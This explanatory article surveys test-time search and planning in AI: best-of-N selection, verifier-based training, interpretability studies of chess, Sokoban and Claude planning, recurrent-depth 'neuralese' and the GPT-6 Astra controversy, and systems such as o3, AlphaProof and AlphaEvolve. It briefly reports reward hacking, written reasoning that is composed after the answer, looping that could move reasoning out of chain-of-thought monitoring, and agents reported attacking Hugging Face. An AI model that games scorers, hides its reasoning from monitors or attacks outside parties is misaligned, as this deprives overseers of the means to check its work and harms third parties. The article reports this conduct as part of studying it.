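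The outputs suggest why more search could hurt. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The search had found text that the scorer overrated, a problem called reward-model overoptimization. On easy problems the model was usually right already, so strong selection by score could improve few answers and had more chances to pick overrated ones.

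The researchers nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 solutions by choosing the best method for each difficulty group. This fourfold reduction doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. A practical system would need an estimate that takes far less compute.

Snell and colleagues also compared the small model plus extra runtime compute with a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer. For equal total compute, the small model may multiply its runtime compute by

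$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

where $M = 14$ and the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens that the model processes in pre-training and writes in use. If it writes 0.16 tokens for every training token, the multiplier is about 258. If it writes 22, the multiplier is only about 16. The small model tended to win on easier problems or under light use, and the large one on hard problems or under heavy use. This agrees with the break-even calculation for search and training, with the added point that extra runtime compute can't make up for knowledge or skill that the model lacks.

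*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can outperform one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when it uses the right search method. The best method depended on the model, the step-level reward model and the difficulty of the problem. This result measures the small model and the reward model together. The combination may be good at picking out mathematical solutions without being good at producing them, and it would lose this advantage on tasks for which nobody has trained a reward model.

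### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models and tree search early in the development of R1, but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a trained model to judge steps also makes reward hacking more likely, and the model needs to be retrained as the policy changes.

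The tree search ran into two other problems. The first was the number of branches. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of options for each token, so the tree grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how often the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck on an answer that was better only than similar ones. The second problem was that DeepSeek could not train a reliable value network, which estimates how good a partial answer is. Without one, the search could not keep improving the policy the way it does in AlphaZero.

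*DeepSeek-R1* explains part of the difficulty in its reasons for not using a value network in reinforcement learning. Such a network has to predict the final reward from unfinished text, and the only feedback comes at the end. Backtracking presumably makes this harder. A chess player can't take back a move that loses the queen, but a model that writes a false equation may correct it 500 tokens later and still reach the right answer.

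One laboratory's experience with one model doesn't show that tree search cannot work for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during reinforcement learning to explore a wider range of solutions, and the trained model can then answer without it. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.46% for the distilled DeepSeek model it was ultimately trained from. That gap reflects all the training between the two models, so it overstates what tree search added.

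### What a checker adds to training

A developer can teach a model to use a long token budget by having it imitate successful long solutions, or by letting it make its own attempts and telling it which succeeded. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) calls the first method verifier-free and the second verifier-based, and proves that the second can scale better.

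Their proof uses a reward that favours both success and speed. A model has a budget of $H$ tokens and collects 1 point per token from the moment it reaches a correct solution. With a budget of 1,000, a solution after 300 tokens earns about 700 points and a failure earns none. Let $n$ be the number of training examples. Each method's shortfall from the best policy reasonably close to the original model then grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

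$$\text{imitation: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{with a verifier: at most } \frac{H}{n}$$

If the token budget and the data both grow a hundredfold, the shortfall from imitation grows tenfold, while the other stays about the same.

The result requires the original model's attempts at a given problem to vary widely in reward, for example because some correct solutions are short and others are roundabout. The model must also have a reasonable chance of producing an attempt clearly better than its own average. Under these conditions, a model trained by imitation has to copy a mix of solutions, including the slow ones, while a model trained with a verifier can learn which of its own attempts to repeat.

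The experiments on MATH used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitation method trained the model to produce traces that each combined several wrong solutions and one right solution. Best-of-N with a trained verifier matched its performance with about an eighth of the test-time compute and about a sixth of the training data. The imitation method did better on problems where the model's attempts varied little, because the verifier had less to choose between and its errors mattered more.

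The theorem supports checking answers with a verifier, but a developer can do that before the model is released, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for search at runtime. Setlur and colleagues group best-of-N at runtime with reinforcement learning because both use a verifier, and they say that they do not study the difference between them. R1 therefore counts as verifier-based even though nothing ranks its answers when it is in use.

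### New abilities or better odds

The benefit of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could itself come from a form of repeated sampling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the base models (the models after pre-training but before this reinforcement learning) could already sample the reasoning paths that the trained models used. As training went on, the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

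Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 5% and problem B with probability 1%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But with 500 attempts and a perfect checker, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

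DeepSeek's own account of R1 is compatible with this view. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the large amount of mathematics and code in pre-training enabled the model to propose plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can then select. If that is most of what happens, such training largely teaches the model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would select from many.

Saying that a solution was already available to a model means little without a limit on the number of samples because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every sequence some probability will eventually produce every answer. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, users have in practice gained an ability.

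Some evidence points the other way. The Stream of Search model went beyond the programs it had learned from, although this was a small model on a single puzzle. Setlur and colleagues' analysis implies that, as the token budget grows, a verifier-based method has to solve new problems as well as finish old ones faster. The most direct reply is the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which continues "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easier to harder. If all of a model's attempts at a hard problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. In principle, a curriculum could get around this, because success on easier problems may raise the model's chance of solving the hard one above zero.

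The two sides may therefore be describing different training runs. A short run on a fixed set of problems can mostly sharpen what the base model already does, while a longer run through increasingly difficult problems may build on each improvement. Comparing coverage at a few hundred samples before and after training would show whether a model has become more reliable, but it can't distinguish a new ability from one that was very rare in the base model.

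### Search or a longer chain

Snell and colleagues compared separate attempts fairly directly with one longer sequence of revisions. They trained PaLM 2-S* to revise its answers by showing it up to four wrong solutions followed by a right one. The model could then write dozens of revisions in a row, and its success rate kept rising beyond the four it had seen in training. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a scorer or a vote still had to choose among the revisions.

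For the same number of answers, revising one answer repeatedly worked slightly better than sampling answers independently. On easy problems, spending the entire budget on one sequence of revisions worked best, presumably because the first attempt needed only minor correction. On harder problems, a mix of revisions and independent samples worked best, since a revision tends to keep the previous answer's approach and a fresh attempt may take another. Some commercial systems now combine several long reasoning chains in a similar way.

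Setlur and colleagues tested s1, a model trained to imitate the long reasoning of a Google model. They gave it a growing token budget and compared it with best-of-N, in which a trained verifier ranked many short answers from another model. Best-of-N scored higher at equal compute on both MATH-500 and AIME. But s1 learned its long chains only by imitation, so the result is weak evidence about chains that come from reinforcement learning, such as R1's. R1 also has the advantage of writing less for simple questions and more for hard ones, whereas best-of-N uses its full budget on both, though DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes overthought simple questions.

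*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a broader comparison, with over 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in every case. Reasoning models also differed in how the quality of their reasoning chains changed with length and problem difficulty, so a compute budget that suits one model can be a poor choice for another.

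Explicit search most clearly helps when right answers are rare, separate attempts differ, and checking an answer takes much less work and is more reliable than finding one. Formal proofs, well-tested software and some research tasks meet these conditions. For example, finding a company that meets five unusual criteria may require reading hundreds of web pages, while checking one candidate may require only five. A longer chain of reasoning is a better use of compute when the first attempt is close to right, or when nobody can tell whether a partial answer is good.

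## Evidence from inside networks: whether trained policies search

A policy without an external search program may still have learned to search within its own layers. Its behaviour can't show whether it searches, because a good move may come from looking ahead or from recognising a familiar pattern. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

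Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the network's activations, such as a move the network will make later. A successful probe shows only a correlation, since the network may not use the information. To test for cause, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish two things that such tests might find. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while search involves generating several plans, or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The claim that a network has a general search procedure is much stronger, because the procedure would also have to work on different kinds of problems.

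### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can tell where on the board it stores information. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides' turns.

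If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter before any rook gets there. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the original board and on a slightly altered one, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the network's preference for the right first move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect.

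They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this one connection to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

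Jenner and colleagues found good evidence that Leela's network represents a plan and uses it, at least in difficult tactical positions. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a chess network compares options in 609 puzzles, focusing on positions with two about equally good first moves. Patching the activations at the destination square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the choice, which is some evidence that the network compares them. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The network used different components for different patterns of moves, and for lines that ended in checkmate. That looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms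 than a general search procedure, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela's network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network chose another. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the late layers tended to favour safer play. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

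Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it had chosen. An outside program that compared just those two positions would have corrected the mistake in those cases. Explicit search is designed to select the highest-scoring option, whereas look-ahead is one of several influences on this network's move.

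### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Two teams studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019 and trained by reinforcement learning, without a search program or a simulator of the game. The network runs three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue developing a plan as it plays.

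Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the future paths of the player and the boxes. They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers edited its activations using the directions the probes had learned, removing the short route from the plan and adding the start of the long one. As a control, they made edits of about the same size with random probes.

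| Layer edited | Player took long route | Player, random edit | Box took long route | Box, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a box's direction worked about half the time, or 82.5% of the time if they counted a change to any workable direction. Both teams showed that the network represents a plan and acts on it.

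The plan also improves with more computation. When Taufeeque and colleagues held the board still for six steps before the first move, the network's success rate rose by 4.7%, though it fell slightly with more than 16 steps. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions, where the network might otherwise push its first box too soon. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five such steps, or 15 more passes through its layers, the plan they read from its activations matched its later moves more closely.

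Training also led the network to take extra steps that gave it more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. New versions trained to lose less reward for standing still than for moving replaced many of the circles with waiting.

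Whether this amounts to search is less clear. Bush and colleagues saw paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network replace routes that did not work. They compared this to a parallel search from both ends, but they based the comparison on inspecting examples. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The amount of waiting a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

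Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. For each direction, the network keeps several grids of numbers. A high number on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Planning then works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
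2. Its weights extend each path by a square at a time.
3. A path that runs into an obstacle picks up negative values, which spread backward and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

In a test of this account, erasing what the network had stored in the 59 grids that hold paths cut its solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids.

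This mechanism generates options, discards bad ones and selects among the rest, so it has most of the parts of a search. It meets the 2024 definition only if the strength of a path reflects how good its outcome would be, which the researchers have not shown. It is also specific to Sokoban, because the weights encode how boxes move in that game and would be useless for chess. Within Sokoban, it can work on much larger levels than those used in training. A network trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4.

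### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming verse. Before the model began a line, its activations represented words that could rhyme at the end. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" before the second line began, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

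The edits show that the word at the end of the line shapes the words before it, so Claude had a simple plan. It also had more than one candidate rhyme, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each and compared the results. One rhyme may just have been more strongly active than the others. Even if Claude did compare lines, a single rhyme wouldn't show that it has a general search procedure.

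Claude sometimes does arithmetic in the same way, settling on a number and then writing a calculation that arrives at it. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, pointed out the parallel. In such cases the written steps come from the answer, so changing them would not reveal how Claude reached the answer.

### Search in the chain of thought

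A chain of thought gives a model more room to search than one pass through its layers. People can also read it, so researchers can count how often a model checks a result, backtracks or starts again. Gandhi and colleagues compared how often Qwen and Llama showed behaviors like these.

Such counts can overstate the amount of search, because a model that writes "let me check" may repeat its answer without testing it. A restart is better evidence if the second attempt takes a different approach, and better still if the outcome of the first attempt affects which answer the model gives.

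An experimenter can test whether the written steps drive the answer by deleting a step, inserting an error or replacing the text with filler, then checking whether the answer changes. Gandhi and colleagues used filler only in training. Their result suggests that the content of the chains affected what Llama learned, but it doesn't show that any particular step determines an answer after training.

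How much the written reasoning matters probably depends on the difficulty of the task. The blog Astral Codex Ten says current frontier models probably have around 100 layers. Information moves up through these layers, and in an ordinary model it can only get from the top back to the bottom through a written token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write intermediate results into its text. On an easier problem, it can work out the answer first and write the reasoning afterwards.

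### Recurrent depth

Recurrent depth loosens this limit by running some of the layers several times before the model writes its next token. In simplified notation, the first layers turn an input $x$ into an internal state $h_0$. A block of layers $f_\theta$ then updates the state $T$ times,

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1,\dots,T$$

and the last layers turn $h_T$ into an output. Every loop uses the same parameters $\theta$. As *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains, the number of loops can therefore increase at runtime without adding parameters or lengthening the text. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The state passes through $1 + 3 \times 2 + 1 = 8$ layers, although the model has parameters for only four.

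Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained an openly documented language model of this kind. It did much better on reasoning tasks when it used more computation at runtime, and it needed no training data showing how to reason. The number of loops before its internal state settled depended on the context. The researchers describe the model as a proof of concept and trained only one at scale.

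More loops mean more runtime compute per token, but the number of loops doesn't show what the model does in them. One model might use ten loops to carry digits in a long addition, and another might use ten to develop and compare three possible proofs. Both would do better with ten loops than with two. The Sokoban network also reuses its layers, and extra passes improved its plan, but researchers had to study its activations and weights separately to find paths competing with one another. Cui and Ye's report of exploration and backtracking in a model that reasons without words suggests that loops can contain search, but not that they usually do.

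### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development had told the outlet that Astra used recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in a model's activations, where people can't read it.

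Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor chains of thought, and he promised more details later. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). OpenAI has more or less acknowledged some use of looping, but neither its statement nor the reports gave the number of loops or the share of layers involved.

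If Pachocki's figure is right, a calculation that needs 100 times GPT-4's sequential depth would still have to pass through at least 49 written tokens. That leaves a good deal of text to monitor, though a token's ordinary meaning may not reveal what the model uses it for. Looping also may not raise the total compute per task. Kahn describes it as a way to make models more efficient, since a smaller network may do the work of a larger one or need to write fewer tokens.

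Researchers disagreed about how much Pachocki's reply settled. Astral Codex Ten explains the case for OpenAI, which is that depth between tokens is what matters for monitoring, and that developers have added ordinary layers for years without similar protests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and Hashim reports that the reply did not fully reassure the critics. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

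Several of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They expected other companies to copy the technique and use more loops, until models could do most of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers would then have to look for search in these models by probing and editing their activations, as they did with the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million parameters.

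## What deployed frontier systems do at runtime, 2024 to 2026

AI companies publish benchmark scores more readily than methods, so most of what outsiders know about commercial systems comes from launch pages, developer guides, a few papers and remarks by employees. These sources describe four arrangements: one long chain of reasoning with adjustable effort, parallel attempts that end in a single answer, groups of cooperating agents, and explicit search with a scorer outside the model. A product can combine several of these.

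### Whether o1 searched

When OpenAI released o1, some outside researchers suspected it ran a search. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, speculated that OpenAI was applying search or backtracking over reasoning tokens. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first thought o1 looked one step ahead and used a verifier to rate each possible next step.

The day after o1's release, OpenAI staff told developers that it was a model and not a "system", and that it wrote a long chain of thought before answering, according to a summary by the engineer Tibor Blaho. At an OpenAI Forum event in October 2024, the OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky described thinking as exploring "within the context itself". The speakers added that the model itself determined how long to think. In a December post quoted by the blog thezvi, Nat McAleese of OpenAI called o1 "just" a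 language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training.

Lambert changed his mind the same month, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. OpenAI's graph of accuracy against thinking time had seemed to imply a way to control the search, such as by setting the number of branches. Lambert pointed out that a laboratory could produce the same graph without search by sampling many chains of thought for each question, sorting them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. He also doubted that tree search would work well on language, for reasons similar to those DeepSeek later gave.

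These statements suggest that o1 most likely used a single chain, but outsiders could not confirm this because OpenAI hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary that it did not guarantee was faithful. The statements also don't establish how o1 learned to write its chains. One of Lambert's readers suggested that a laboratory could search during training, turn the results into chains that move from a worse answer to a better one, and train the model to write such chains in one pass.

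### From 10,000 samples to a learned check

OpenAI did build explicit search around one version of o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a model with extra training in programming that competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Each of the six problems has subtasks that earn points separately. The system worked in four steps:

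1. It sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. A learned scorer rated each program, with penalties for errors on the model's own tests and for failing the public ones. Each group received the average score of its programs.
4. The system submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and lowered a group's score each time it submitted from it.

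With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing submissions at random from the same samples would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The samples therefore already included many correct programs that the selection method had missed.

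OpenAI also tested its models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that gives players chess-style ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2,214 |
| Early o3 | 2,724 |

The extra training in programming added 134 points, and selection added 407, most of it from the simple filter. Without a hand-built selection method, o3 scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs, and compared the results. OpenAI's engineers had hand-built a partly similar check into o1-ioi, but o3 learned its own through reinforcement learning. This scorer is partly outside the network because the computer runs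 the code, but the model decides what to test and how to respond to a mismatch.

On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can reach this level, but the test still involved a good deal of selection. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, and the contest counted the best result on each subtask. o3 also had more training and more recent data than o1-ioi. The result shows that o3 did not need an elaborate selection method, but it does not show how well a single o3 chain would have scored.

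o3's results on ARC-AGI raised the same question. A single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars, and a reading quoted on Simon Willison's blog took this as a sign that o3 was searching through an enormous number of possible chains of thought. ARC Prize's figures from December 2024 suggest a simpler explanation. The expensive setting used 1,024 samples per puzzle and the cheaper one used 6, but in both cases a sample averaged about 55,000 tokens. The additional compute went into more chains of the same length. The figures don't show how OpenAI turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

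### Effort settings and parallel attempts

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists effort settings from "none" to "max". At launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) said that max gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* likewise described max as more time on a single problem. All of this can happen within one chain of thought, and none of these descriptions mentions a separate scorer.

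GPT-5.6 also has a "pro" mode, which users can combine with any effort setting. OpenAI says only that it performs "more model work" and returns one final answer. Customers pay for all the tokens from that work and, according to the guide, don't need to ask for several candidate answers. Both details fit a system that samples several answers and selects or merges them, but also one that drafts an answer and then reviews it. OpenAI disclosed slightly more about GPT-5 pro in August 2025, when it said the model used parallel test-time compute.

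Google and xAI describe their most expensive settings similarly. Google DeepMind said Gemini Deep Think uses "parallel thinking" to explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering. An advanced version of Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. xAI said Grok 4 Heavy uses parallel test-time compute to consider several hypotheses. Neither company published how many attempts its product makes or how it chooses among them.

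Merging several answers demands different things of a model than selecting one. If Deep Think wrote five proofs and returned the one with the highest score, it would be doing best-of-5. If it read all five and wrote a sixth, the trained policy would combine them, and the final proof could use a lemma from one attempt and a correction from another. Merging can therefore produce a better answer than any of the samples, but it doesn't need a separate score to decide the outcome.

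When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it described how it got its high-compute results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software problems. The company generated several fixes for each problem, discarded those that failed the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 72.7% to 80.2%. This was explicit search, but Anthropic described it as a method for the benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the model handled customers' requests the same way.

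### Several agents on one task

GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI told developers that a primary agent assigns tasks to subagents and combines their results. On its launch page, the company compares ultra with a single agent on three benchmarks, which test command-line work, searching the web for hard-to-find information, and demonstrating software vulnerabilities.

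| Benchmark | One agent | Ultra | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Raschka had expected ultra to score about the same as max, and the gains are modest. Ultra's main advantage may be speed, since OpenAI's charts show that several agents reach a given score sooner than one, though they use more tokens in total. To test whether cooperation itself helps, OpenAI would have to compare ultra with one agent given the same total number of tokens, or with four independent attempts and a scorer.

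Whether ultra searches depends on how the primary agent divides the work. If two agents try to fix the same bug and the primary agent keeps the better fix, the system is searching, because it generates two options and selects one. If one agent reads a company's accounts while another reads its contracts, they are splitting up the job. OpenAI recommends multi-agent use for tasks that split cleanly into independent parts, which suggests that the main purpose is to divide the work. It hasn't published how often agents attempt the same part.

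OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is evidence that the company runs its models far more than before. But the figure combines the number of tasks with the compute spent on each, so it doesn't show how much longer the models work on a typical task.

### Search with a scorer outside the model

Explicit search is easiest to document in research systems, whose developers usually publish the procedure. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a method much like o1-ioi's to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. Their system samples many programs from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits from each group in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal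 Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a later system that instead receives specialised training and then repeatedly refines its solutions at test time. Samadi and colleagues note that companies claiming similar results with their own models often don't disclose their methods.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* presents a tree search that can use several companies' models on one problem. At each step, the search either starts a new attempt or refines an existing one, depending on the scores so far. A separate program controls the branches, so this is explicit search even when each model also writes a long chain of thought.

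#### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The search for a proof works as follows:

1. The system receives a problem in Lean. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.
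2. A network reads the current state of the proof, meaning the known facts and the goals still to prove. It proposes tactics, which are short commands that carry out a proof step, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
3. Lean runs each tactic, and either rejects it or returns the new state.
4. A tree search like AlphaZero's chooses which states to extend. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the proof needs all of them, so the search rates that tactic by its hardest part.
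5. The search ends when no goals remain, and Lean verifies the complete proof.

AlphaProof's network learned from about 80 million formal statements, which another model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, tries to prove them, and trains on its successes. The network gradually specialises in the original problem while continuing to attempt it.

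AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level. Contestants have nine hours over two days for all six problems, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for a single one. Its training at test time used hundreds of TPU-days per problem (TPUs are Google's AI chips).

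At test time, AlphaProof runs the AlphaZero loop on a single problem and its variants. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so selecting more strongly among candidates cannot reward an invalid one. But if the problem is mistranslated into Lean, AlphaProof could still prove the wrong statement.

#### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs instead of proofs. Its language models stay fixed while the programs change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this cycle:

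1. A user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database as a parent, and puts it into a prompt along with other programs and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the parent's code. A smaller model supplies many ideas quickly, and a larger one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
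4. The evaluation function runs the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that the system wastes little time on poor candidates.
5. The database stores promising programs and keeps some variety among them. Any of these can become a parent in a later round.

AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 using Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and a faster piece of code that shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

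Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of model samples can be enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used millions. They don't give a price per result. Evaluating candidates can take more compute than generating them, and they consider about 100 compute-hours for one candidate acceptable. A version that always restarted from the original program instead of building on its own improvements did clearly worse on the two tasks they examined, so the results depended on more than repeated sampling.

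#### TTT-Discover and the AI co-mathematician

TTT-Discover adds training at test time to this kind of program search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model produced 512 attempts, many of which started from earlier solutions, a program scored them, and the training then updated the model's parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average reward, but TTT-Discover favours the highest-scoring attempts because a discovery needs only one excellent solution.

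The method improved the best known bound for a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, and produced GPU code that ran up to twice as fast as earlier work. A run cost a few hundred dollars. AlphaEvolve relies on larger proprietary models, so comparing the two shows what training on the problem can add to a weaker model. The method also makes "test-time compute" harder to define, since much of the compute goes into training a model that may never be used on another problem.

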